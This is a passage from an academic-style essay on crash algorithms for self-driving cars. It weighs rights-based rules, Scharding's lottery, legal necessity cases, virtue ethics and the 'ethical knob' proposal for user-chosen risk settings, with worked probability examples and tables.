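The two definitions differ on whether the passenger is involved. If the car takes no evasive action, it hits the four pedestrians and the passenger is unharmed. The passenger is therefore uninvolved under the rights definition, so the car may not go right either and has to kill the four. Under the claims definition, the passenger is involved, having chosen to ride in the car and benefited from it. The four pedestrians are involved too, so the car must go right to minimise harm among the five. Hübner and White deliberately leave the choice of definition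 open, although it makes a difference of three lives.

The rights reading looks worse in a case where a car's brakes fail as it approaches a busy café, and it can miss the café only by swerving into an oncoming car with one person inside. The diners will be hurt if the car does nothing, so on the rights reading they are involved and the oncoming driver is not. The car must therefore hit the café, even though its customers are among the people Hübner and White set out to protect. The rights reading also assumes that staying on course counts as doing nothing, which is doubtful when the car itself is the threat.

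The claims reading works better in the café case, but a child who has to cross a road to get to school has hardly "voluntarily entered traffic". Most pedestrians also gain little from the cars around them. It seems more accurate to treat claims as a matter of degree. A passenger who chose the car and benefits from the ride has a weaker claim than someone crossing the road, who has a weaker claim than someone on the pavement. In the running case, this still favours going right.

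Software can use only a rough version of this ranking. A car may be able to detect a kerb, but it can't tell whether a pedestrian in the road was careless, ran after a dog or was trying to help someone who had fallen. A workable rule would probably protect people in certain places, such as pavements and traffic islands, instead of judging why each person was there.

Trolley cases often hide this issue because the person on the side track is already standing where trolleys run. Kamm (2024) asks whether one may redirect a trolley off its track and down a slope towards someone far from any track. She compares this to diverting a flood from a large city to a country town with few people. A car has no track and can reach almost anyone on the street, so kerbs and lane markings have to show where people are exposed to traffic, as rails do for trolleys. Hübner and White also observe that the drawings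 in surveys about crash algorithms generally show everyone on the road or stepping onto it. Approval of harm minimisation in such surveys is therefore weak evidence that people would accept it when the victim is sitting in a café.

The constraint cannot forbid every risk to bystanders, because any car that drives past a pavement imposes a small one. Suppose that going left carried only a 1 per cent chance of killing the pedestrian, while going right still carried a 40 per cent chance of killing the passenger. It would be hard to tell the passenger's family that the car had to go right. Deontologists need some threshold below which a car may endanger a bystander, and the argument from rights and claims does not provide one. A fixed limit does have a practical merit. Hübner and White point out that human drivers can more easily predict a car that never enters certain areas than one that is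 always recalculating.

### Equal standing and Scharding's lottery

Nyholm takes from Kantian ethics the lesson that we should choose crash rules we would be willing to have as universal laws, so that nobody gets an unjustified advantage. A rule that every car must protect its own passengers is universal in form, but people who never ride in cars would bear the added risk and get none of the protection. The idea that people have equal standing also helps explain why the motorcyclist with the helmet would object to becoming a target for taking a sensible precaution.

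Equal standing is harder to interpret when one option kills four people and another kills one. Consequentialists also believe that everyone's life has equal worth, and conclude that the car should kill the one. Scharding rejects this conclusion. She argues that killing the smaller group on the basis of numbers alone disrespects the humanity of the people in it. She would have the car hold a lottery in which each option's chance is proportional to the number of people it saves.

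The certain version of the running case involves six people. Going left saves five of them, going right saves five and going ahead saves two. These numbers add up to 12, so the car goes left with a probability of 5/12, right with a probability of 5/12 and ahead with a probability of 2/12, or 1/6. The expected number of deaths is

(5/12 × 1) + (5/12 × 1) + (1/6 × 4) = 1.5

An equal lottery would give each option a 1/3 chance and cause two deaths on average, whereas a harm-minimising car would always cause one. Minimising harm gives no reason to choose left over right, so the comparison below assumes that the car tosses a coin.

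| Rule | Chance of death for each of the four ahead | Chance of death for the pedestrian on the left | Chance of death for the passenger | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm minimisation with a coin toss | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Scharding's weighted lottery | 1/6 | 5/12 | 5/12 | 1.5 |
| Equal lottery | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2 |

Only the equal lottery gives all six people the same chance of survival. The weighted lottery gives each person equal influence on the odds. In this case, the odds are the same as if the car picked one of the six at random and then chose at random between the two options that spare that person. The four pedestrians are more likely to survive because there are more of them to be picked, but the passenger and the pedestrian on the left are each as likely to be picked as anyone else. Scharding can therefore say that her car will probably kill fewer people without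 deciding whom to kill on the basis of numbers alone.

The obvious objection to the lottery is that one time in six the car kills four people when it could have killed one. If a fleet met the case a thousand times, the lottery would cause about 500 more deaths than harm minimisation. The people it is meant to respect also gain little. Compared with the coin toss, the lottery cuts the risk to the passenger and the pedestrian on the left by 1/12 each, but raises the risk to each of the four by 1/6. That seems hard to justify to the four, whose claim to life is just as strong.

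Scharding's supporters could answer that the lottery causes, on average, less than one more death per crash than harm minimisation, however many pedestrians are ahead. With n pedestrians instead of four, the chance of hitting them is 1/(n + 2), and the lottery causes (n − 1)/(n + 2) more expected deaths. With 40 pedestrians, the car would hit them about once in 42 crashes, for an average of 0.93 extra deaths per crash. This limit is some comfort to a regulator looking at averages, but it is an odd defence for a deontologist and doesn't help the 40 people who are hit when they lose the draw.

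The lottery's odds also depend on how engineers list the options. Suppose the software treats two slightly different paths straight ahead as separate manoeuvres, each of which kills the same four people. The numbers saved are now 5, 5, 2 and 2, and the chance of killing the four rises from 1/6 to 4/14, or about 29 per cent, although nothing on the road has changed. To prevent this, the software would have to group manoeuvres by their victims before the draw.

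Uncertain outcomes cause more trouble for the lottery. In the risk version of the running case, the expected number of survivors is 4.8 if the car goes ahead, 5.2 if it goes left and 5.6 if it goes right. Weighted by these figures, the lottery would choose the three options about 31, 33 and 36 per cent of the time. The expected number of deaths would be 0.78, barely below the 0.8 from giving each option an equal chance and nearly twice the 0.4 from going right. This suggests that engineers could not simply extend the lottery to ordinary traffic. It does not refute Scharding's argument, because she designed her lottery for crashes in which every option is sure to kill someone.

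A more limited use of chance would avoid most of these problems. The car could first rule out going straight ahead, since that would kill more people, and then choose at random between left and right if both victims had equally strong claims. Scharding would object that this rules out one option on numbers alone. But the four pedestrians can reply that ignoring three additional deaths also fails to take people seriously.

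### What the necessity cases allow

*Rightful Machines and Dilemmas* (2019) takes a different Kantian approach, arguing that designers of moral machines should focus on what Kant called duties of right, or justice, rather than duties of virtue. For Kant, an action is rightful when it "can coexist with the freedom of every other under a universal law". This approach suits software, which can obey a rule without good motives. It also makes it natural to look at how courts have treated people who killed one person to save others.

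The relevant defence is necessity. A defendant who pleads it admits to doing something the law normally forbids, but argues that the alternative was worse. In Mouse's Case of 1608, a passenger on a barge threw another passenger's box, which held £113, overboard to keep the barge from sinking in a storm. The court did not make him pay for it. The same reasoning would let a self-driving car wreck a parked van to save someone's life. Whether necessity can also justify killing is a harder question.

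Nyholm notes that Filippo Santoni de Sio and Geoff Keeling have both applied the doctrine to self-driving cars. Santoni de Sio begins by separating excuses from justifications. An excuse protects someone who did wrong under terrible pressure, such as a passenger who panics on a sinking ship. Programmers working months before a crash can't claim an excuse, so they need a justification, which makes an otherwise unlawful act lawful.

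English courts have rarely accepted necessity as a defence for killing. In 1884, a court convicted the shipwrecked sailors Tom Dudley and Edwin Stephens of murder because they had killed and eaten a cabin boy, although they expected to starve otherwise. Lord Coleridge asked how anyone could compare the value of lives, and said that killing the boy was no more necessary than killing one of the men. In 2000, the Court of Appeal allowed surgeons to separate conjoined twins, although the operation was certain to kill the weaker one. Doctors expected both girls to die within months without it.

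Santoni de Sio finds three features that made the twins' case special. The weaker twin was impeding the other's survival, she would soon have died anyway, and a public authority approved the operation in advance. The pedestrian on the left in the running case is not endangering the four, and will live if the car stays away. A government could supply the official approval by regulation, but the other two features would still be missing. Santoni de Sio concludes that it seems unacceptable to program cars to systematically hit people who would not otherwise have been involved.

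He also reports an argument by the legal scholar George Christie that if it is lawful to divert a trolley towards someone, that person's family may not lawfully stop the diversion, and others may even use force against the family if they try. By the same reasoning, a father who saw a car swerving towards his daughter on the pavement would have no right to block it, for instance by pushing a heavy bin into its path. Anyone who finds that absurd has a reason to doubt that the swerve was justified.

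Keeling objects that none of this should persuade a utilitarian, who does not accept the rights that Santoni de Sio relies on. He looks instead for a principle that rival theories could share. On his reading of the twins' case, a harmful option is justified if it is at least as good for everyone as each alternative, and better for someone. Economists would call it the only Pareto-efficient option.

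Keeling gives the example of a self-driving car that comes round a blind bend on a narrow country road and meets a speeding human driver. If the car brakes, both its passenger and the other driver will probably die. If it swerves off the road, only its passenger will. Swerving leaves the passenger no worse off and the other driver much better off, so Keeling thinks it is justified. Utilitarians can agree because swerving saves a life, and deontologists can agree because it kills no one who would otherwise have lived.

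This principle is useful in the few crashes it covers, but it doesn't resolve the running case. The passenger does best if the car goes left or ahead, the pedestrian on the left does best if it goes right or ahead, and the other four do best if it goes left or right, so no option is best for all six. The principle allows a car to kill only people who would have died anyway, so it cannot justify killing someone who would have lived, even to save a larger number.

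An American case, *United States v. Holmes* (1842), comes closer to that question. After a shipwreck, crew members threw 14 passengers out of an overcrowded lifeboat to stop it from sinking. Justice Baldwin told the jury that the crew owed duties of care to their passengers, and that sailors who were not needed to navigate the boat had no right to sacrifice passengers to save themselves. A carmaker owes similar duties to its customers, but it also has duties to pedestrians, who have made no agreement with it and had no counterpart in the lifeboat.

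Baldwin also suggested that the crew might have had a necessity defence if they had drawn lots. Lawyers still disagree about whether he stated the law accurately. If he did, this gives some support to deciding a crash by chance. However, lots drawn in a lifeboat would normally give each person the same odds, which is true of the equal lottery but not of Scharding's.

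## What virtue ethics can say about the crash

Virtue ethicists have trouble telling a car what to do in a crash. Gurney describes their method as working out which traits an ideal person would have and then trying to acquire them. Some writers on robot ethics like this approach because a programmer could list the traits and a machine could learn them through practice. But Gurney finds that traits such as courage, patience, optimism and industry offer little guidance for a crash algorithm.

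One difficulty is that a computer can add up expected deaths but has no obvious way to measure how patiently a car turns left. Another is that a car may have no character to judge. Aristotle thought a brave act must come from someone who knows what they are doing, chooses it for its own sake and has a settled disposition to act that way. A car that steers into a truck has no fear to overcome. Evans, de Moura and colleagues (2023), in *Automated Driving Without Ethics*, discuss whether the term "artificial moral agent" suits such a car. They propose a strategy that uses predefined measures of accident risk, which a car can apply without having a character.

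Cecchini, Pflanzer and colleagues (2026), in *Goodness behind a wheel*, deny that self-driving cars are moral agents in the human sense, but think the cars' goals and driving styles work somewhat like intentions and character. For example, a car that never forces its way into a gap drives as a patient person would, whether or not the car itself can be patient.

### What a good driver would do

Rosalind Hursthouse, a leading modern virtue ethicist, holds that an act is right if a virtuous person would characteristically do it in the circumstances. Programmers could therefore ask what a careful, just and courageous driver would do and make the car do the same. British law similarly measures driving against that of a careful and competent driver.

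The clearest guidance comes from carefulness, but most of it applies before the crash. A careful driver who saw a stalled truck and people nearby would slow down in case someone stepped out. At 20 mph, a car has about 44 per cent of the energy and braking distance it has at 30 mph. In many real versions of the running case, that driver would stop in time or hit someone slowly enough for them to survive.

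If the car can't stop, the programmer can imagine a driver alone at the wheel, facing the passenger's risks. In the risk version, turning right gives this driver a 0.4 chance of death, while turning left gives the pedestrian a 0.8 chance. A just driver would be reluctant to escape by endangering people who have no car to protect them, especially since the driver brought the danger to them. A courageous driver could act on that reluctance and turn right.

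This agrees with harm minimisation, but for a different reason. If turning right carried a 0.85 chance of death, a harm-minimising car would turn left, but a driver who felt responsible for the danger might still choose the truck.

The version in which death is certain is harder. Aristotle placed courage between cowardice and rashness, and good people could disagree about whether it requires accepting certain death to spare one stranger. Many would admire a driver who turned right, but few would call one who turned left a coward. The example of a good driver probably rules out killing four people to save oneself, but it doesn't settle the choice between left and right. Hursthouse accepts that some dilemmas are tragic and that even a virtuous person can't come through them unscathed, but a programmer still has to choose which way the car turns.

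### Whether anyone can be brave with another person's life

The lone driver risks their own life, but a self-driving car risks its passenger's. A taxi driver who jumped out and let the cab carry a customer into the truck would not be courageous, however many pedestrians survived. The car has no life to lose, and its programmer is not in danger. Courage therefore can't justify a rule that sends the passenger into the truck. Justice might, because the passenger benefits from the journey and has a seat belt, but deontologists can already make that argument by comparing people's claims.

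A passenger could show courage by choosing, before setting off, a car that would turn right. Lifeboat volunteers also commit themselves before they know whether a storm will come. However, a parent who chose this setting would also commit the child in the back seat, who has not volunteered. If the law imposed the setting on everyone, passengers would be obeying a rule, which takes no particular courage.

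Gurney reports a poll of readers of the robotics site Robohub on the tunnel case, where the car must kill either a child or its occupant. Sixty-four per cent would have the car hit the child. Among those who would sacrifice themselves, 36 per cent gave altruistic reasons, 14 per cent said that the child had longer to live, and 11 per cent did not want to live with the guilt. If all the other respondents chose self-sacrifice, only about one in eight of everyone polled did so for altruistic reasons. An online poll is weak evidence of how people would behave, and it can't show what courage requires. But it does suggest that a mandatory rule of self-sacrifice would force on many passengers a sacrifice they would not volunteer to make.

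Care for the passenger still matters after the car has chosen a direction. Gurney notes that a car driving off a bridge to spare a school bus could roll down its windows to give its occupant the best chance of survival. In the running case, a car turning right could tighten the passenger's seat belt, hit the truck at the least dangerous angle and call an ambulance. An engineer trying to minimise harm would approve of these three measures, but could easily miss them by thinking only about which way to steer.

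### The people who build the car

Engineers, managers and perhaps companies have characters, so a virtue ethicist can judge them instead of the car. Nyholm says that failing to program cars for accidents is like thinking the Titanic needed no lifeboats because it was unsinkable. He also calls it deeply irresponsible to plan only for the easy cases and hope the hard ones will be rare. Regulators can look for this irresponsibility before anyone is hurt.

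A company's character also shows in how it answers for a crash. After the Mountain View bus crash, Google accepted partial responsibility and promised to update its software. In May 2016, a man died when his Tesla, in Autopilot mode, hit a white truck that its sensors had not detected. Tesla promised to improve the sensors but did not accept responsibility. A virtue ethicist would examine this kind of evidence, though it doesn't prove that Google was more virtuous, since Tesla expected its drivers to supervise Autopilot.

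Also in 2016, the Mercedes representative Christoph von Hugo said the company's self-driving cars would always put their owners first. After an outcry, he said his remarks had been taken out of context and Mercedes had not decided. A virtue ethicist might object to the retraction as much as to the policy, because the retraction left buyers and pedestrians unsure what the cars would do.

In the running case, virtue ethics rules out some reasons for choosing a setting but not the setting itself. An engineer who programs the car to go left because passengers pay and pedestrians don't is unjust. An engineer who chooses the same setting because they believe a carmaker has a special duty to the people in its care may be mistaken but isn't necessarily a bad person, even though the car kills the same pedestrian in both cases.

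Virtue ethics gives a firmer answer about deception when we use it to judge designers. A virtue ethicist can object to Nyholm's example of a car that misleads buyers about its ethical setting, even if nobody exposes the lie.

It is less clear whose character counts when a large organisation makes the decision. Even if every engineer is careful, the company may release a car too early because its schedule leaves no time for another round of tests. The fault then lies in how the company works, including who can delay a launch and what happens to employees who report problems.

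### Cars that make their users more careful

The philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh argues that a car's design affects how carefully people use it and how responsible they feel. Nyholm concludes that designers should build cars that help people act carefully and responsibly. Such cars would be what Mark Alfano calls "moral technologies", which help to bring out virtues in people.

Gurney describes a Volvo system that partly fits this idea. It gives drivers a chance to act well by alerting them when they cross a lane line without signalling and suggesting a break if their behaviour indicates drowsiness. If the warnings fail, the car tightens the seat belts and tries to stop, regardless of the driver's character.

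As cars take over more of the driving, their users have fewer chances to exercise these virtues. On a view that goes back to Aristotle, people are responsible for an action only if they control it and understand what they are doing. A passenger reading a book does not control the car and may not know what is happening on the road. Nyholm cites John Danaher's worry that automation could weaken our capacity for moral agency and leave us as mere "moral patients", whom others act upon.

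Keeping the user involved can also be dangerous. Gurney reports that Google planned to keep a human ready to take over, but dropped the plan because people did not make trustworthy co-pilots. If Google was right, relying on users to stay alert might make them feel more responsible but also make the road less safe.

In the running case, an attentive user might have noticed the stalled truck and slowed the car earlier. But once a crash is unavoidable, the user rarely has time to take over. Making users more virtuous therefore doesn't determine which way the software should turn the car.

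### Putting virtue into a simulation

In *Investigation into the Role of Rational Ethics in Crashes of Automated Vehicles* (2015), Kumfer and Burgess used a simulation to compare virtue ethics with utilitarianism and respect for persons, a broadly Kantian principle. They concluded that utilitarian programming would probably lead to the fewest deaths.

That result is unsurprising, because a utilitarian car is designed to minimise harm. A virtue ethicist could also question whether any fixed rule for ranking manoeuvres captures the theory. Suppose a programmer represents courage by having the car always put the risk on its own occupants. In the running case, the car turns right. But with five passengers on board and one pedestrian in the road, it would still turn right, killing five people to spare one. A courageous person would see that this was rash. The programmer could add an exception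 for large numbers of passengers, but each exception would bring the car closer to minimising harm. A high death toll in a simulation may therefore reflect a crude translation of virtue ethics into code.

### Scoring the agent, the deed and the consequence

Another approach is to make character one consideration among several. In *Toward Implementing the ADC Model of Moral Judgment in Autonomous Vehicles*, Dubljević (2020) proposes using the agent-deed-consequence (ADC) model of how people make moral judgements. According to this model, people form positive or negative impressions of someone's character, what they did and what resulted, and combine these into an overall judgement. People may therefore accept a broken rule if the person who broke it meant well and the outcome was good. The three parts correspond roughly to virtue ethics, deontology and consequentialism.

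In Dubljević's proposal, however, the agent score measures the character of other road users rather than the car's. His main example is a truck attack like the one in Nice in 2016, which killed 86 people. A car that only counted lives would hit one pedestrian to avoid an oncoming truck carrying five attackers. Dubljević would have cars tag the truck as an enemy once it had repeatedly rammed people. They would then stop weighing the attackers' lives against pedestrians' lives, and cars with no passengers might form a roadblock.

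This would make cars harder for attackers to exploit, but the tag records behaviour, which is only a rough guide to character. A driver having a seizure might also hit several people in a row, and discounting that driver's life would be unjust.

Nobody in the running case is an enemy, so the agent score is the same for all three manoeuvres and can't affect the choice. Turning right has the lowest expected number of deaths, so the car would choose it unless doing so broke an important rule. Suppose turning right meant crossing a solid line, and the software treated going ahead as lawful. The car would then drive at the four pedestrians only if crossing the line counted for more than 0.8 deaths, the difference between the expected deaths from going ahead (1.2) and turning right (0.4). Dubljević also proposes that stalled vehicles transmit a "malfunctioning" signal, which would probably help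 more because it could warn the car to slow down before it reached the truck.

Dubljević leaves the weights of the three parts to further research, but the studies so far disagree about them. In *Morality on the road*, Pflanzer, Cecchini and colleagues (2025) asked 274 philosophers to rate drivers' conduct from 1 to 10. In one story, a caring or abusive parent drives a child to school, stops or speeds up at a yellow light, and either arrives on time or has a minor collision. Character, rule-following and outcome all affected the ratings. Obeying the rules raised them most, by 2.73 points, compared with 1.08 for a good outcome. In a second story, about taking a cat to the vet, these factors explained very little of the variation in ratings.

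Cecchini and colleagues then tested 457 professional ethicists, who either read the stories or watched them as videos. They also showed videos to 146 students on a 360-degree screen. The table gives the change in average rating when each factor was good instead of bad.

| Group and format | Driver's character | Following the rules | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethicists, text | +1.06 | −1.37 | +1.97 |
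| Ethicists, video | +3.72 | +1.66 | +0.13 (not significant) |
| Students, 360-degree video (personal ratings) | +3.27 | +0.88 | +0.73 |

Only character significantly raised the ratings in all three groups. The ethicists preferred drivers who broke the rules, although the philosophers in the earlier study had read very similar stories and strongly preferred drivers who obeyed the rules. Cecchini and colleagues have no compelling explanation, but suggest that readers may have seen the violations as minor breaches of convention. Because this preference reversed between studies, an engineer could hardly use the results to set fixed weights.

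The effect of character may also be exaggerated, because the bad drivers were strikingly cruel and the videos opened with scenes of that cruelty. All the drivers were human, and none of the incidents was life-threatening. Neither study found that people who favoured different ethical theories weighed the three factors significantly differently. That is encouraging for anyone seeking shared rules for everyday driving, but these people may still disagree about whom a car should kill in a crash.

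Participants also knew how each journey ended, whereas a car has to act on risks. Pflanzer and colleagues warn that knowing the outcome can lead to moral luck, in which people judge a driver more harshly because a risk happened to turn out badly.

Even stable results would not show that people's judgements were right. Dubljević replies that "ought implies can", so facts about human beings can limit what morality requires of them. But this shows only that morality can't demand the impossible. A car could follow many different rules, so the principle gives little reason to choose the one that matches people's average judgement. Dubljević also argues that a model combining intuitions from three major theories deserves the benefit of the doubt until critics show what is wrong with it.

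A later version of the model comes closer to what virtue ethicists usually care about. In *Moral Complexity in Traffic*, Cecchini and Dubljević divide a car's decisions into driving style, compliance with traffic rules and the distribution of risk, and suggest separate ethical settings for each. Cecchini and colleagues think a car could show good character through how it accelerates and brakes, and through courtesy at junctions. In the running case, a car with a considerate driving style would approach the stalled truck slowly. If it still could not stop, the setting for distributing risk would have to determine whom it endangered.

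## The case for letting users choose the setting

Supporters of a personal ethics setting would let a car's user choose how it distributes risk in a crash. They argue that where thoughtful people disagree about whom a car should hit, the user has a better claim to decide than the manufacturer. They can make this argument without showing which ethical theory is right.

### The car as its owner's proxy

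The philosopher Jason Millar, who devised the tunnel case, reaches this view through an analogy with the internal cardiac defibrillator, a small implant that shocks the heart when it detects a dangerous rhythm. He imagines a patient, Jane, whose implant saves her life at work with a series of jolts, each like a kick from a horse. As she nears the end of her life, Jane has to consider whether to leave the implant on, so that it will try to resuscitate her, or have it switched off and be allowed to die.

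Millar calls the implant a moral proxy. In medicine, a proxy is someone, often a relative, who makes decisions for a patient who can't. An ideal proxy passes on what the patient would want without adding their own opinions. An implant that follows Jane's own choice may come closer to this ideal than a grieving relative would. If it follows a setting that her doctor or the manufacturer chose, it acts as their proxy, even though her life is at stake.

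Doctors once routinely made such decisions for their patients, and commonly lied to them. Doctors now call this paternalism, and informed consent has replaced it. Patients must be able to understand the decision, make it freely, choose from a reasonably full set of options and change their mind later. Millar concludes that designers are ethically required to give the implant a switch, and that they should not make the switch needlessly hard to use.

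He then applies the same reasoning to the tunnel case, where the choice is between the child and the car's occupant, Steve. Suppose engineers at Google have programmed the car to protect Steve whenever the car is not legally at fault. If Steve believes he ought to risk his life for a child, the car acts against his convictions when his own life is at stake. Millar thinks leaving Steve out of the decision is paternalistic even if the engineers happen to choose what he would have chosen.

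Anders Sandberg and Heather Bradshaw-Martin start from responsibility instead. They expect self-driving cars to make decisions that would count as moral if a human driver made them. Since the cars will not be moral agents, some person has to answer for those decisions, and that could include programmers, managers, owners and passengers. They would simplify this by keeping responsibility as close to the user as possible. Manufacturers would offer cars with different ethical profiles, within limits, and each user would choose the one closest to their settled convictions.

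The two arguments can lead to different conclusions when nobody is in the car. The owner of a driverless delivery van could still take responsibility for its setting, as Sandberg and Bradshaw-Martin want. But Millar gives Steve the decision because Steve's life is at risk, and the van's owner may be safe at home.

### Where the comparison with medicine breaks down

Jane gives up only her own protection when she switches off her implant, whereas Steve's setting also determines whether the child lives. No hospital would let a patient accept a risk on behalf of another patient. Nobody can ask the child, even though Millar's reason for asking Steve also applies to the child.

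The medical comparison therefore supports only part of what a personal setting would allow. It gives Steve a strong claim to tell his car to hit the wall, because people may generally accept risks to themselves to spare others, but it gives him no claim to tell the car to hit the child. Likewise, the passenger in the running case may choose to collide with the truck, but needs a further argument to justify sending the car left into a pedestrian.

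Millar could reply that the tunnel case has no objectively right answer and somebody has to choose. That is a good argument against leaving the choice to an engineer at Google, who has no better claim to make it than Steve. It works less well against a legislature, which is accountable to the child's parents as well as to Steve.

Passengers who did not choose the setting raise a similar difficulty. Millar describes a Canadian case, *Re S.D.*, in which the parents of a severely disabled seven-year-old boy refused a routine operation to unblock a shunt that drained fluid from his brain. They believed that surgery would only prolong his suffering. The Supreme Court of British Columbia found that refusing was not in his best interests. So even in medicine, a court may overrule people who decide for someone else. The state has the same reason to take an interest when a parent's setting also applies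 to the children in the back seat.

A car that acts as the user's proxy should also reflect the user's attitude to risk. Someone who expects at most one serious crash in a lifetime might accept the certainty of a broken leg to avoid a very small chance of death. A regulator considering thousands of crashes could conclude that this policy causes far too many broken legs for the few deaths it prevents. Users and regulators can therefore disagree about settings even when neither is being selfish.

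### A knob with three positions

Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor (2017), in *The Ethical Knob*, turned the idea of a personal setting into a control that a manufacturer could build. The simplest version has three modes:

- In altruistic mode, the car always sacrifices its passengers to save people outside.
- In impartial mode, it counts everyone equally and minimises the number of deaths. If the numbers are equal, it follows a preset preference or chooses at random.
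- In egoistic mode, it always saves its passengers.

In the version of the running case where the outcomes are certain, the altruistic car turns right and kills its passenger. The impartial car needs its tie-break, since turning left or right would kill one person either way. The egoistic car avoids the truck, but its mode does not determine whether it hits the one pedestrian or the four. Contissa and colleagues hold that when the passenger's life is not at stake, the knob should make no difference and the car should kill as few people as possible, so the egoistic car should go left.

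The two outer modes take no account of how many people would die. An altruistic car carrying five people would kill them all to spare one pedestrian, while an egoistic car would kill any number of pedestrians to save one passenger. Few people who think of themselves as altruists or egoists would endorse those results in every case.

Buying a car with a fixed profile would give users much the same choice, but a knob lets them change it from one journey to the next. A driver who normally prefers the impartial mode might switch to the egoistic one with a child on board. Contissa and colleagues also suggest that the egoistic mode could protect the user's family when they are outside the car. The car would then have to recognise family members in the street, and it would steer towards other people because they were not related to the user.

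The knob is also meant to make self-driving cars easier to sell. Contissa and colleagues share the worry that a compulsory impartial setting would put buyers off, and that manufacturers left to themselves would favour passengers. A knob avoids the first problem, but cars may still favour passengers because users mostly prefer cars that protect them.

### Putting a number on the passenger's life

Three modes are enough only when the car knows who will die. For risky choices, Contissa and colleagues let the knob turn continuously. Its position, x, is the weight given to a passenger's life, and 1 − x is the weight given to the life of anyone else. Suppose swerving endangers only the passenger, with a chance of death p, while holding course endangers only one other person, with a chance of death q. The car compares

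weighted harm of swerving = x × p

weighted harm of holding course = (1 − x) × q

and takes the option with the lower figure.

In their example, the user sets x at 0.6, giving the passenger's life a weight of 0.6 and anyone else's a weight of 0.4, so the passenger's life counts 1.5 times as much. Swerving has a 0.5 chance of killing the passenger, and holding course has a 0.9 chance of killing the other person. The weighted harms are 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 for swerving and 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 for holding course, so the car swerves. If the other person's chance of death is 0.7 instead, the weighted harm of holding course falls to 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28, which is less than 0.30, so the car holds course.

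Rearranging the comparison shows why. The car swerves only if

x < q / (p + q)

When q is 0.9, the limit is 0.9 / 1.4, or about 0.64. A setting of 0.6 is below that, so the car swerves. When q is 0.7, the limit drops to 0.7 / 1.2, or about 0.58. The same setting is now above the limit, so the car doesn't swerve. An impartial user, with x at 0.5, would have the car swerve in both cases.

The table adds two more extreme settings that Contissa and colleagues discuss.

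| Knob position (x) | Passenger's life relative to another's | Passenger's risk if the car swerves | Other person's risk if it holds course | Weighted harm: swerve | Weighted harm: hold course | What the car does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.25 | 0.35 | Swerves |
| 0.6 | 1.5 times | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.36 | Swerves |
| 0.6 | 1.5 times | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.30 | 0.28 | Holds course |
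| 0.95 | 19 times | 0.1 | 1 | 0.095 | 0.05 | Holds course |
| 0.99 | 99 times | 0.02 | 1 | 0.0198 | 0.01 | Holds course |

In the last row, the car kills someone for certain rather than swerve, which would have a 2 per cent chance of killing its passenger and a 98 per cent chance of killing nobody. At this setting, the car will accept another person's certain death whenever the risk to its passenger is above 1 in 99.

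A much milder preference is enough to change the outcome in the risk version of the running case. Turning right scores 0.4x and turning left scores 0.8(1 − x), so the car turns right as long as x is below two-thirds. If a user values their own life at slightly more than twice a stranger's, the car turns left, which doubles the expected deaths from 0.4 to 0.8. At the end of the dial, where x is 1, everyone outside the car has a weight of zero, so hitting four pedestrians scores the same as hitting one. An engineer would have to stop the dial just short of 1 or add a rule for ties.

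When more people are involved, the car multiplies each weighted harm by the number of people who face it. Contissa and colleagues take the example that gave 0.30 against 0.36 and put four passengers in the car and two people outside. Swerving now scores 0.30 × 4 = 1.2 and holding course 0.36 × 2 = 0.72, so the car holds course even though the knob setting hasn't changed. This is reasonable, but it makes it hard for users to know what they are agreeing to. Someone who picks 0.6 would need to work through many possible crashes to understand what that ratio means for the people around them. Choosing a ratio without that understanding doesn't meet Millar's standard of informed consent.

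The knob also leaves open how the car should combine harms to different people. Contissa and colleagues imagine a car that can go straight, with a 0.9 chance of killing one pedestrian, or swerve, with a 0.6 chance of killing each of three passers-by. The expected deaths are 0.9 and 1.8, so a utilitarian car goes straight. A car following the maximin rule swerves, because that lowers the highest risk any one person faces from 0.9 to 0.6, which Contissa and colleagues find counterintuitive. A person who did not know which of the four they were would have a 0.9 / 4 = 0.225 chance of dying if the car went straight and a 1.8 / 4 = 0.45 chance if it swerved.

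They are more sympathetic to maximin when the injuries are certain and differ in severity. For instance, a car might have to either leave one person unable to use either leg or leave three people each unable to use one leg. They think it arguable, though very debatable, that the car should injure the three. A user could have firm convictions about such cases but couldn't express them with a dial that only weighs passengers against everyone else.

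### Who answers for the choice

Contissa and colleagues think a knob would change who is legally to blame. They compare a human driver who did not create the danger, a programmer who fixes the car's behaviour, and a user who sets the knob. The table shows how they judge each person in three crashes.

| If the car stays on course | If it swerves | Driver who stays on course | Programmer who makes the car stay on course | User with a knob |
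|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several pedestrians die | One passer-by dies | Can justify it, as letting people die | Doubtful | Setting is irrelevant; the car should swerve |
| One pedestrian dies | The passenger dies | Can plead necessity | Depends on the jurisdiction | May plead necessity for an egoistic setting |
| Several pedestrians die | The passenger dies | Can plead necessity | Cannot justify it anywhere | May plead necessity for an egoistic setting |

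Legal systems define the necessity defence differently, but Contissa and colleagues identify two common requirements. The defendant must have faced a present danger of serious harm that they did not voluntarily cause and could not otherwise avoid, and their response must have been proportionate to that danger. Unlike a driver about to hit a truck, a programmer at a desk is not in danger, and the law is much less settled about people who kill one stranger to save another. It may therefore be unlawful for a programmer to write into the software a choice that a driver could lawfully make. The knob is supposed to solve this by returning the decision to someone whose own life is at stake.

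The weak point is the word "present", because a user who turns the knob in the driveway is in no more danger than the programmer. Contissa and colleagues say that users can't rely on the difference between killing and letting die, because they choose the setting in advance. It is hard to see why choosing in advance should defeat that defence but not necessity. The third row is also doubtful because several deaths seem out of proportion to the one they prevent. Contissa and colleagues wonder whether necessity could cover a user who values their own life 99 times more than a stranger's, and leave it to regulators or courts to decide how much selfishness is too much.

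The defence is even weaker when the person who set the knob is not in the car. An owner who lends out a car with an egoistic setting is protecting someone else's life, so the owner is in much the same position as the programmer.

Even a user with a defence in criminal law might have to compensate the victim's family. Contissa and colleagues therefore expect insurers to charge more, or cover less, when a user picks a selfish setting. Users would then pay for some of the risk they create, but the higher premium might not deter many of them. Suppose a million cars on the egoistic setting face three crashes like the running case between them each year, and turn left every time. They would cause 3 × 0.8 = 2.4 expected pedestrian deaths. If insurers paid £2 million for each death, the cost would be £4.80 per car per year, and anyone who wanted the setting would surely pay it. The premium would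 matter more if the knob also governed ordinary driving, where small risks arise on every journey.

### Lin's objections

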